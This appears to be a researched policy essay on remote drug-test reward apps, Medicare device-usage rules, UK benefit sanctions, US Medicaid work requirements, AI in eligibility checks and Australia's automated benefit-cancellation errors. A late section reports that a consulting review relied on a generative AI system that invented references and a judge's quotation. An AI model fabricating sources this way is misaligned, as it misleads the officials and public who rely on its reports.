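The smallest studies had no comparison group. Hallgren, Duncan and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility, Engagement, and Usability of a Remote, Smartphone-Based Contingency Management Program*, offered DynamiCare's app to methamphetamine users at a large university health system. Patients completed 35% of the tests the app requested, and 31% of the completed tests verified abstinence, so only about 11% of requested tests did. *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine* describes a more encouraging trial of another app, in which 55% of 49 participants finished eight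 weeks. A month later, 56% of survey respondents reported no recent use, but only 16 people had responded.

Companies have released products faster than researchers have evaluated them. D'Arcey, Zedan and colleagues (2026), in *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery*, found 21 commercial apps and devices for people recovering from opioid addiction, but peer-reviewed evaluations of only eight. The Baltimore researchers may produce better evidence, but they expected to enroll their last patients in spring 2026 and will follow each one for a year, so full results cannot arrive before 2027. According to CenterWatch's *Contingency Management for Drug Use*, Wake Forest University is running a trial of DynamiCare's app against a sham version and had finished recruiting by March 2026.

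### What went wrong in practice

The methamphetamine patients missed many tests, and interviews with 14 of them help explain why. All 14 described trouble with testing (Chang, Ketron and colleagues, 2026, *Smartphone-Based Contingency Management for Patients Who Use Methamphetamine*). One patient filmed the test with the phone's ordinary camera, which made it invalid, and on another attempt the same patient's saliva did not reach every panel of the kit. Other apps interrupted recordings, and patients had to start again. The kits were too bulky to carry around, so a prompt at work could mean a trip home. One patient would wake at nine or ten to find that a prompt with a two-hour limit had arrived at eight, East Coast time.

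None of these failures indicates whether the patient had used methamphetamine. Each is a false flag if the patient was abstinent, and each costs the patient $8.42 or more. Some patients also ran out of kits and waited too long for new ones, or waited for money to reach their cards.

The interviews probably understate the problem because they included only people who had completed the set-up, which involved two video calls and two practice tests. Of the 28 people who enrolled, 13 never completed it. Many of the 14 interviewees still valued the program. Eight found testing helpful, and one said that the thought of losing the payment had mattered when they were close to a relapse.

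Clinicians had different worries. They could follow their patients on a web dashboard and received monthly updates. Many liked that the program ran without them, but several felt cut off from it. One said the clinic had treated the app like an outside referral, where "you just wash your hands of it", and regretted not doing more to keep patients motivated. Some worried about privacy because patients had to film themselves, and another clinician disliked that a private company from outside the health system provided the program.

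### When the device's record ends a benefit

A patient who misses a saliva test loses a few dollars. Under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, a patient can lose more because of what a device records. People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, and many use a bedside machine that blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. The machine logs how many hours it is used.

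Under the coverage rules in force in 2025, Medicare paid for a trial of about three months. To keep the coverage, a patient had to use the machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights during some 30 consecutive days of the trial. A clinician also had to see the patient between the 31st and 91st day and record that the symptoms had improved. Medicare stopped paying for patients who fell short. They could qualify again only after a clinician looked into why the treatment had failed and they repeated the sleep test at a sleep center.

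A fixed threshold like this can fail someone who wears the mask for more hours than someone who passes. A patient who wears it for four hours on 21 nights out of 30 passes with 84 hours, while one who wears it for three hours and 50 minutes every night fails with 115.

It is hard to tell whether the rule makes people use the machine more. Many patients would reach four hours without it, so the share who pass is little evidence of its effect, and Medicare applies the threshold to all its new patients, which leaves no natural comparison group. The prospect of losing the machine might keep some people using it through the first uncomfortable weeks, but the rule might equally take a machine away from someone who was getting used to it slowly. The rule makes more sense as a limit on spending, since it stops Medicare from paying for machines that nobody wears. Its most useful medical feature is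 the visit to the clinician, who can find problems such as a leaking mask.

### What remote checking gains and loses

The clearest gain is that an app or device can check behavior more often. Half the carbon monoxide from a cigarette leaves the body in about four and a half hours, so a smoker could easily pass a weekly test at a clinic. Two breath tests a day are much harder to get around, but no clinic could ask people to come in that often.

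Apps extend contingency management to more patients, but not to all of them equally. Fewer than 10% of American methadone clinics offer it, and an app spares clinics much of the work. But many of the Baltimore patients are poor and have no stable housing. Shelters offer little privacy for filming a test at a random hour, and patients lose kits and phones or have them stolen. The researchers replace these and help with mobile data, but they doubt that ordinary clinics could sustain that support.

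An app could plausibly save money, since software handles the schedule and the payments. But people still have to watch the videos, mail the kits and answer calls for help, and none of these studies measured whether an app program costs less than a clinic program.

The main loss is the conversation that follows a missed test. A clinic coordinator who sees a patient twice a week can ask what happened and may learn of a relapse, a new job or an eviction. The Baltimore app sends a notice that the patient has missed a test and that another will come. The methamphetamine program gave each patient a guide who was in recovery, and most of the patients interviewed valued the contact, but the researchers later began paying patients to attend the weekly meetings to increase participation. *Addiction specialists' perspectives on digital contingency management* (Getty, Metrebian and colleagues, 2025)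 reports interviews with 22 British specialists, who saw promise in remote rewards but wanted them to support other treatment, not replace it. A modest first step would be to have someone who knows the patient call after a missed test.

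## Do benefit penalties move people into work?

Unlike clinics that pay patients for clean drug tests, welfare offices mostly rely on sanctions, usually to push people toward a job. If sanctions don't help people find work when human officials apply them, an AI agent that applied them faster would mainly add to the harm.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. Claimants agree on a list of duties with an official called a work coach, and most who earn little or nothing have to look for work. If a claimant fails in a duty without good reason, the law requires the DWP to cut the payment, which is called a sanction. No code defines a good reason, so officials decide case by case. More than nine in ten sanctions are of the two mildest kinds, mostly for missed appointments. For a job seeker, a sanction of this kind lasts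 until they comply, plus 7, 14 or 28 days depending on earlier failures.

### What happened to sanctioned claimants in Britain

*The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2023) compares sanctioned claimants with others between January 2016 and April 2019, adjusting for differences in background. It gives separate results for leaving the benefit, finding work and earnings afterwards.

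Sanctioned claimants left Universal Credit at a rate about 8% higher than they would have without a sanction. But their rate of leaving for a job on an employer's payroll fell by 24%, while their rate of leaving without one rose by 86%. These figures imply that, of every 100 people who would leave without a sanction, roughly 71 would go to a payroll job. With a sanction, about 108 would leave in the same time, but only 54 of them for a payroll job. The data don't show how the other 54 supported themselves. Some may have been self-employed, which payroll records miss, and others may have relied on a partner or had no income.

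People in low-paid jobs can keep claiming Universal Credit, so a fall in exits to payroll jobs doesn't mean fewer people found work. When the analysts counted everyone who moved from the job-search group into work, whether or not they stayed on the benefit, sanctions slowed the move by only 3%. Claimants with a health condition moved 23% faster, and those with children 7% slower.

In the six months after leaving the job-search group, sanctioned claimants earned an estimated £34 a month less than they would have without a sanction. They worked almost as many months but for lower pay. The estimated loss was £15 a month for people with only a first sanction and £94 for those who had reached a third.

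The earnings result depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, sanctioned claimants' average monthly earnings rose from £162 before their time in the job-search group to £396 after it, a gain of £234. Other claimants' earnings rose from £349 to £494, a gain of £145. The £34 loss appears only after the analysts allow for age, benefit history, local jobcentre and other differences. Some adjustment is clearly right, because sanctioned claimants were younger and more often single, and their earnings might have recovered faster anyway. But the adjustments turn a relative gain into a loss, so the estimated size of the effect could easily be wrong if they are imperfect.

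The results on leaving the benefit have a different weakness. A claimant who has already decided to give it up may stop attending appointments and be sanctioned before leaving. The sanction would then appear to cause a departure that would have happened anyway. The department acknowledges that its method may not have fully accounted for hidden differences between the groups.

DWP finished the draft in August 2020 but did not publish it until April 2023, after freedom of information requests and three decisions by the information regulator. By then, the department had made more people subject to sanctions (Markson, *Long-suppressed DWP report shows benefits sanctions 'slow progress into work'*, 2023). In November 2025 the Bishop of Leicester asked for the government's recent assessment of whether sanctions help people into lasting work. In reply, the minister pointed to the same draft (Church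 in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about benefit sanctions*, 2025).

### Faster exits to work in other countries

Most studies elsewhere have found that sanctions speed up job-finding. *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2013) used Swiss records to separate the effect of a formal warning from that of a benefit cut. Both led people to find jobs faster, but also led more people to leave the labor force. People whose benefits were cut went into jobs that paid less and ended sooner, and the net effect on their later income was negative.

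*The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review. Its systematic search found 94 quantitative studies from high-income countries. The reviewers did not pool the results into a single estimate, and they judged the evidence to be generally poor because few studies could show that sanctions caused the outcomes.

| Evidence | Leaving benefits | Finding work | Afterwards |
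|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, UK | 8% faster | 3% slower | £34 a month less in earnings |
| Arni and colleagues, Switzerland | Faster, with more people leaving the labor force | Faster | Lower pay and shorter jobs |
| Pattaro and colleagues, 94 studies | More people neither working nor looking for work | More people in work | Worse and less stable jobs, with more hardship and poor health |

Economists explain this pattern by arguing that a sanction makes unemployment less bearable, so people search harder and accept lower pay. It also makes giving up both the benefit and the job search more attractive, particularly to people with little chance of being hired. Taking a low-paid job early can still be better than spending months without one, but in Switzerland the lower pay and shorter jobs outweighed the gain from starting sooner.

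The British result on job-finding may differ because Universal Credit also covers people who have hardly worked, while much of the foreign research concerns unemployment insurance, which covers people with a recent work record. Pattaro and colleagues point out that many European countries also have a second layer of social assistance below their insurance benefits. In the UK, the US and Australia, a sanction can leave someone with no other cash income. The Swiss researchers also used a stronger method, which models the hidden differences between sanctioned and other claimants. DWP accepts that its weaker method could explain the difference in findings. The evidence supports the claim that sanctions speed up job entry for people close to employment, but gives much less reason to expect this among claimants with long gaps in work.

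### Health and hardship

Between 2013 and 2018, the Welfare Conditionality project, a study by six British universities, repeatedly interviewed people subject to such rules, 339 in all according to the University of York's *Welfare conditionality is ineffective*. The researchers also interviewed 52 people involved in policy and held 27 focus groups with staff. According to Dwyer (2018), who led the project, they concluded that sanctions do little to motivate people to seek paid work and often cause serious financial and personal harm. Wright, Johnsen and Scullion (2018), three of the project's researchers, reported that sanctions worsened existing illnesses and led to new ones.

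Interviews like these can show how a penalty harms people, but not how many would have found work, or fallen ill, without it. The quantitative studies in the international review also link sanctions to hardship and health problems, and some link them to child maltreatment. Most of these studies are observational, so poor health may sometimes have caused the missed appointment that led to the sanction. Even so, a sudden loss of income would probably increase debt and hunger among people with no savings. *Welfare sanctions and conditionality in the UK*, an evidence review for the British anti-poverty charity JRF, found that sanctions fell disproportionately on people under 25.

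### The threat may matter more than the penalty

Research on sanctioned claimants leaves out most of the people sanctions are meant to influence. Claimants who attend every appointment because of the threat are not recorded as sanctioned. DWP's *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (2023), published alongside the study, gives this as the department's main defense. The sanction rate fell below 3% during the study period, so even a small benefit to everyone else could outweigh the losses to those penalized.

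A small loss of earnings among sanctioned claimants isn't enough to show whether the whole system helps people into work, and simple arithmetic supports the department on this point. Suppose that one claimant in ten is sanctioned at some point and then earns £34 a month less. Averaged across all ten, the loss is £3.40 a month, so if the threat of sanctions raised average earnings by £4 a month, it would more than make up for the loss. This calculation leaves out the benefit payments themselves, as well as debt and illness, and it balances one person's loss against other people's gains.

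The department has less evidence that the threat has this effect. It cites randomized trials of how often job seekers had to sign on at a jobcentre, which found that people moved into work sooner under conditions backed by sanctions. But the trials changed the frequency of contact, not the penalty, so the extra meetings may have helped by themselves. The department also cites a 2015 survey in which 72% of Universal Credit claimants agreed that the possibility of a sanction made them more likely to look for work. This suggests that the threat increases effort, though extra effort doesn't always lead to a job.

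Better support comes from Switzerland. *The Effect of Benefit Sanctions on the Duration of Unemployment* (Lalive, van Ours and Zweimüller, 2005) found that closer monitoring shortened unemployment even among people who received no sanction. This finding is probably the best argument for penalties in welfare. It also suggests that an agency could get part of the effect from warnings and regular contact, without cutting many payments.

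A threat can only change behavior if people understand it. Griggs and Evans, in *A review of benefit sanctions*, found that claimants knew penalties existed but rarely knew what would trigger one or how to get it reversed. Sanction decisions also vary widely across the UK, according to an analysis by the think tank IPPR described in Lancaster University's *New evidence suggests welfare sanctions don’t help people into work*, and the differences seem to reflect the habits of individual jobcentres. Software could make those decisions more uniform, but it would need to be as good as the better officials at recognizing a valid reason for missing an appointment.

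### Arkansas asked for a report every month

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first American state to take Medicaid away from people who did not meet a work requirement. The rule initially applied to adults aged 30 to 49 who had gained coverage when the state expanded the program. They had to spend 80 hours a month working, studying, volunteering or doing similar activities, unless they were exempt, for example because of illness or a dependent child.

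Arkansas used its own records to excuse many people from reporting. Everyone else had to report on a website each month, using an email address and a code the state had mailed them. The site closed every night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the state did not accept reports by phone until December. Anyone who failed three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the following January. The rule was fixed, and it treated a month without a report the same as a month without work.

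By the end of 2018, about 18,000 people, nearly a quarter of those subject to the rule, had lost their coverage. A federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*. They estimated that more than 95% of the people the rule targeted either already met it or should have been exempt. If so, fewer than 5% were breaking the rule, yet nearly 25% lost coverage, which would mean roughly four in five of the failures were recorded in error. The estimate relies on self-reports from a phone survey, but it would have to be badly wrong for most of the 18,000 people who lost coverage to have broken the rule.

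Employment among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 did not rise significantly compared with older and younger adults in the state or with people in the other states. The share of the target age group without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. A third of the people subject to the requirement had not heard of it.

This comparison covers everyone in the target group, not only those who lost coverage, so it can pick up the effect of the threat, which DWP's study could not. It isn't conclusive about threats in general, since the program ran for less than a year and many people didn't know about it. A survey could also miss a small gain in employment. But the rule had little room to raise employment. If over 95% of people were already complying or exempt, even a perfectly effective threat could have changed the behavior of fewer than one in 20.

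Sommers and colleagues surveyed the state again in late 2019. In *Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas: Two-Year Impacts on Coverage, Employment, and Affordability of Care* (2020), they reported that most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court's decision, and they still found no gain in employment. Of people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half had serious problems with medical debt and 56% had put off care because of cost.

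### Georgia asked for proof first

Georgia never expanded Medicaid in full. Since July 2023 its Pathways to Coverage program has offered insurance to adults with incomes up to the poverty line if they can show 80 hours a month of qualifying activities. Applicants have to prove this before they get any coverage, whereas Arkansas removed people who were already covered.

A little over 4,000 people enrolled in Georgia's program in the first year, far fewer than the state had expected. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that Georgia had spent about twice as much on running the program as on medical care. Some of that was a one-time cost for building computer systems, so the ratio should fall if enrollment grows. The enrollment figures are weak evidence on whether the condition moves people into work, because people must already be active to enroll. But they do show that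 a reporting requirement can keep enrollment low without penalizing anyone enrolled.

### The national rule for 2027

Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, states must apply a work requirement by January 1, 2027 to adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Medicaid expansion. The standard is again 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work program, or at least half-time study. A monthly income of $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also meets the standard, so someone paid $20 an hour can meet it in 29 hours.

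The Act exempts many people, including:

- parents and carers of a child aged 13 or under or of a disabled person
- people who are pregnant or have recently given birth
- people who are "medically frail", which covers disabilities, serious illnesses and substance use disorders
- people in drug or alcohol treatment
- people who already meet the work rules for food assistance.

States can also excuse people for a month because of a hospital stay, or because they live in a county with high unemployment or a declared disaster.

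States have to check each person at least every six months and must use the reliable data they already have before asking for documents. The income test makes this easier because payroll records usually show earnings but often not hours. If the data don't show that a person complies or is exempt, the state sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove one or the other while coverage continues. The federal government can let a state that is making a good-faith effort to comply delay until the end of 2028.

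Automatic matching should prevent some of the errors seen in Arkansas, but Arkansas matched records too, and the people who still had to report for themselves were those whose activities were hardest to find in a database. Payroll files don't show cash jobs, unpaid care or volunteering, and people who haven't seen a doctor recently may have no record of an illness that should exempt them. The Congressional Budget Office expected the requirement to leave about five million more people uninsured by 2034.

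### Could AI handle the paperwork?

Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) reported in September that six state agencies had committed to using AI tools for the new checks and 21 more were considering it. It summarizes an article by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Himaja Nagireddy, a doctoral student. They argue that AI could help states manage the work, but only if they limit it to tasks it does well.

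Some of those tasks are simple lookups, such as finding a county's unemployment rate or checking whether someone is enrolled in Medicare Part B. Language models can also find the relevant facts in a scanned pay stub or a clinician's handwritten notes, which older eligibility software could not do. Mello and Nagireddy suggest that such tools could approve clear cases automatically and pass doubtful ones to staff. They are more wary of using AI to decide who is medically frail, because that requires judging whether a condition "significantly impair[s]" the person's ability to work or volunteer.

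An approval tool seems the most promising use of AI in this area. If it can approve people but never remove them, its mistakes will sometimes cost the state money, but they won't leave an eligible person without insurance. It also reduces the amount of reporting, which is where most of the harm in Arkansas seems to have started. But it needs a document to read, so it would not have helped the many Arkansans who didn't know they had to send anything.

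States also have reasons to use AI less generously. They can face federal enforcement for keeping ineligible people enrolled, while the harm from removing eligible people falls on those who lose coverage. Mello and Nagireddy expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose which of these errors to risk. A state could set the same model to send doubtful cases for approval or for removal, and outsiders couldn't tell which it had chosen from accuracy figures alone.

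The other condition is competition among suppliers. Thirty states plan to keep their existing suppliers, citing lack of time, untested products and cost. Sixteen of the 30 use a company whose earlier Medicaid eligibility algorithms made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Adding a language model to a faulty eligibility system won't correct its existing faults, though staying with a familiar supplier is understandable when the deadline is weeks away.

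### Software that chooses cases for review

American states already use AI in food assistance, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), to look for payment errors, not to check whether people have behaved as required. Under the 2025 Act, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%.

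*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) describes how states have responded. Michigan's tool combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives possible errors a risk score, and the vendor says it helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia expects to have the same system fully running in early 2027, and Florida's lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning.

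Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions. These systems flag cases for attention and do not impose penalties, but a flag can delay a family's benefits while someone checks. Michigan has not disclosed how often its flags are wrong. States also have a financial incentive to lower their main error rate, which doesn't count eligible people who were wrongly turned away, so a state could improve its rate while turning away more of them.

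The UK is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, which is not itself a sanction. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on November 19 that staff would make all the decisions, though researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. If the model selects one group more often, reviews will find more errors in that group even if all groups make errors at the same rate. The department could guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of claims and comparing the results.

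### When the website is down

A week after that report, late on Thursday, November 26, DWP detected a cyberattack and took its online services down as a precaution. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit lost access to their online journals, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). The journals record claimants' duties, and claimants use them to report changes and message their work coaches. Universal Credit came back online on December 2, while some other services were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

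The department said it would not sanction anyone who, because of the attack, missed an appointment or failed to update their details. Regular payments continued, but so did sanctions the department had already processed. A claimant serving one might have been unable to send a message online to challenge it or to show that they had now complied.

Despite the promise, claimants still needed evidence that they had tried to report changes. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* told people to report changes by phone and write down when they called, whom they spoke to and what they said. If they couldn't get through, it told them to note how long they had waited and try again the next day. The Universal Credit helpline is open only on weekdays, so someone who found the site down on Friday evening had to wait until Monday to call. By then the department had put 600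 extra staff on its phone lines.

People could make an exception here because the failure was national news. A claimant whose own phone breaks, or who runs out of mobile data, misses the same deadline but has no announcement to point to. Scott (2026), in *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, an opinion piece about Connecticut, argues that online access also requires a working device, computer skills and time. A fixed-rule system would record the same failure to report in all these cases, unless someone had written a rule for outages. Arkansas closed its own site for ten hours every night. An agency that penalizes missed online deadlines should at least log when its site was down and accept reports by phone or on paper.

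## What happened when Australia automated its benefit penalties?

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework took effect in July 2018. Under its rules, officials judged whether a job seeker had a good excuse, and fixed-rule software then carried out the heaviest penalty by itself. In Britain, by contrast, an official decides whether to impose each Universal Credit sanction. Australia's employment department, DEWR, sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, rules on the most serious failures.

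About seven in ten job seekers in the main program deal with an employment services provider, usually a private contractor. The department used 41 providers at 1,486 sites, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), and spent about A$1.26 billion on the program in 2024–25. Providers help people look for work, but they also set most of the job seekers' duties and record failures to meet them.

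### From a missed appointment to no payment

| Stage | What leads to it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Zone | Joining the program | Provider sets the duties | No demerits |
| Warning Zone | First demerit | Provider | Payment stops unless the person responds within five business days |
| First capability check | Third demerit | Provider | Return to the Green Zone, or stay in the Warning Zone |
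| Second capability check | Fifth demerit in six months | Services Australia | Return to the Green Zone, or enter the Penalty Zone |
| First penalty | A failure in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia | Loss of one week's payment |
| Second penalty | Another failure | Services Australia | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third penalty | Another failure | Services Australia judges the excuse, and software cancels | Cancellation and a four-week wait |

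Leah, an invented job seeker, looks after her father, who has dementia, but hasn't told her provider. Her job plan requires regular appointments and a set number of job applications. One morning she misses an appointment because her father has wandered off. Out of embarrassment she says she forgot, so the provider rejects the excuse and records a demerit. At her third demerit, the provider has to check whether she can realistically meet her plan's requirements. She still doesn't mention her father, and the provider finds that she can.

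After two more demerits, she talks for about half an hour to a Services Australia officer she has never met. Under the agency's guidance, officers should decide the same day from the evidence on record and not delay unnecessarily by seeking more. If Leah explains about her father, the officer may well find that she can't meet her duties, and her demerits will go back to zero. If she doesn't mention him, she will probably enter the Penalty Zone, and she can't appeal against the finding that puts her there.

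Her payment now stops as soon as the provider records another failure, without the five days she had before. Three failures without a reasonable excuse would cost her seven weeks' payment, or about A$2,500 at the lowest rate of the main unemployment benefit. After the third, she would have to apply again and would return to the start of the Penalty Zone. Leaving that zone takes three months without a failure. Missing a job interview can send a person straight to the next capability check, so some people reach the penalties faster than Leah.

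In 2023–24, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 job seekers, but only 6,895 of those people (less than 1%) received a financial penalty. For the rest, payments usually resumed.

### The question the software left out

Until April 2022, an official who found that a job seeker had persistently failed in their duties then had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the law required the official to reduce or cancel the payment. The official recorded the failure, and at the third penalty the software cancelled the payment immediately.

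An amendment that took effect on April 8, 2022 changed "must" to "may". Officials now also had to decide whether the penalty was right for the person's circumstances. The government gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. If Leah did this after a night awake with her father, an official might reject tiredness as an excuse but still think four weeks without income was far too harsh.

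But the software cancelled the payment as soon as an official rejected the excuse, so the process had no step for making that decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials did not consider the second question themselves. Between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024, the two agencies made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions, affecting 964 people.

In every one of these decisions, an official talked to the job seeker, considered the excuse and recorded a finding, so the agencies could have described the process as having a human in the loop. But the official controlled only the finding and had no say over the penalty. An AI system that set penalties itself after officials confirmed the facts would have the same weakness.

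Probably more than these 964 people lost money this way. The amendment also gave officials discretion over the one-week and two-week penalties, and the department told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes to its processes. The department did not pause those smaller penalties until March 2025.

### Why nobody noticed

The department believed the amendment would bring the law closer to existing practice, so it did not change the software. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how automated the process was, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. They later said they had never designed the change to support automated decisions.

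Services Australia nearly caught the mistake in April 2021. While the department was drafting the bill, the agency asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. Afterwards the department repeated that it expected no changes to policies or processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. The government introduced the bill within a month.

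Routine testing was unlikely to find the error. The department tested its software against business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code, but it could not show the Ombudsman that it also tested against the law. The instruction to cancel was still in those rules after Parliament had changed the law, so the software could pass every test and still make unlawful decisions. Services Australia had a separate check for decisions that lacked legal support, but its staff thought these cancellations were lawful.

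The software also had faults unrelated to the amendment. One kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. The department's IT staff found it in April 2020, but the department didn't release a fix until 2023. Together with a similar error, it affected 1,165 job seekers. The repairs then caused a third error, which imposed 99 incorrect penalties on 73 people. A fourth, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their duties.

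### Ten months to stop

Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on July 4, 2024.

Some of that delay is understandable, because a department can't suspend part of a law every time a lawyer raises a doubt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman left open whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought the department knew enough to stop once it had the draft advice. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the consequences if the lawyers were right. Continuing payments for a few more months would have cost the government little by comparison, and it could have absorbed the loss.

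The software cancelled the payments of another 45 job seekers under a separate rule, for people who fail to reconnect with their provider within four weeks. The department paused that rule on September 24, 2024, and the pause should have protected these job seekers.

The department was also slow to tell the people affected. It made no announcement in July and first mentioned the problem in quarterly statistics in November. As late as February 7, 2025, Services Australia wrote to a job seeker that their next failure could end their payment, although these cancellations had been on hold for seven months. The department began contacting the 964 people in June 2025, about three years after the first of them had lost their payments.

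### Who lost their payments, and what they got back

First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16% of the people using providers' services. They lost payments this way at about four and a half times the rate of everyone else. The software applied the same rule to everyone, so the difference arose earlier, in the duties people had, the demerits they collected or the excuses that officials accepted. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not establish which of these caused it.

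About a quarter of the 964 had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only vulnerabilities that someone had entered in the person's file. Leah's duties as a carer would not have appeared.

By December 1, 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964. The average payment was about A$1,445, roughly the four weeks' benefit that a cancellation took away. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a further claim.

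The department offered compensation only to people who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. It thus estimated that considering circumstances would have spared about two thirds of those who lost payments. This is the best available measure of how much difference discretion would have made, but it is rough. The reviewers knew that the original decisions were unlawful, which may have made them more lenient than an official would have been in 2022. They also worked from old files that often lacked detail, so they could have missed good reasons to continue payments in some of the other cases.

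The 313 people who received no offer could send more information, and 54 had done so by December. The Ombudsman considered this approach unfair because it made people document events from up to three years earlier to fix the agencies' error. The objection is strong, since someone who lost their rent money in 2022 may have moved several times, and the letter that opened the review didn't give the date of the cancellation.

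### Mistakes made by people

People had already made many mistakes before a case reached the last stage, so the software did not simply remove a reliable human safeguard.

From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers whose providers had recorded enough failures to bring them to the second capability check. It found that 51% were not capable of meeting their duties. In about 60% of these cases, the main reason was information that the job seeker had only just disclosed, so it would be wrong to blame the provider for all of them. But about one in five of all those assessed were found incapable mainly for other reasons.

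People may already have told their provider some of the "new" information, but they don't know whether the provider wrote it down. The Commonwealth Ombudsman watched some of the agency's interviews and found the providers' records minimal and generic. In those interviews, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how much they were willing to tell a stranger.

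The other figure is stronger evidence of error. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. After talking to the job seekers, it rejected 27% of the reports, or about 4,900. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as attending at the wrong time or place. Each accounted for 21% of the rejections. In another 7%, there had been no failure, for example because the person had attended on time or had never received a proper notice.

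All of these flags were wrong. Payments in the Penalty Zone stop as soon as the provider reports a failure, so people with a valid excuse lost their income while they waited for someone to hear it. This is the main argument for notifying people before suspending their payments. The true error rate could well be higher than 27%, since a conversation helps only those who can explain themselves.

The department's own checks also found problems. It removed 19% of the failures it reviewed for people heading for the Penalty Zone. It also looked at a set of capability interviews in early 2024 and found that in 54% of them, providers did not follow the correct procedure for changing a person's duties after finding that the person could not meet them. This meant a provider could agree that the duties were unrealistic but still leave them in the plan.

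Providers faced few consequences for mistakes. Over two years the department issued them 11 warning notices and put one on a performance improvement plan. It asked 29 providers to explain inappropriate use of the framework, but only from May 2024. Unlike job seekers, providers got the benefit of the doubt when the department had too little data to rate them on a measure. It rated them "moderate", which meant they were meeting expectations.

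The conversation with Services Australia was still the most effective check in the system. Officials caught thousands of mistakes this way that no validity test in the software could have found, because the facts were not in any database. An AI agent that decided from the file alone would have missed most of them. An agent that called each person might have learned more and had more time to listen than an official, but Leah would still have had to trust it enough to mention her father.

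### A review with invented references

In late 2024 the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the software followed its own policy and rules. The review ran from December 2024 to June 2025, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's summary, it found that the system had become increasingly unstable, that its logic did not match the policy or the law, and that its flaws had already harmed job seekers. Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. Brookes reported in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* that the review also compared Australia's scheme with those of other countries and found it unusually punitive.

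Then Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book, supposedly by a colleague. Rudge had never heard of it, and it was well outside the colleague's field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that the report also cited other works that did not exist and quoted words that a federal judge had never written. Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system. Deloitte sent the department a written apology on October 14, 2025. It refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to Senate testimony described in The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. The department published a further corrected version in February 2026.

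Deloitte, which had an interest in defending its report, said that the corrections did not affect its findings. The main findings do have other support, because the Ombudsman used the agencies' own records and answers to reach similar conclusions about the gap between the law and the software, and the department has accepted those conclusions. The invented references do more damage to the report's legal and academic discussion, where readers have to rely on the citations. They also show that a check on an automated system can fail in much the same way as the system itself, when people approve text or code without comparing it with the source it is supposed to reflect.

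### The claim of 300,000 more

In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported an analysis that found the government had illegally cancelled the payments of more than 300,000 Australians. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites the article but does not adopt the number, and refers only to "concerns" about cancellations under the rule on reconnecting within four weeks.

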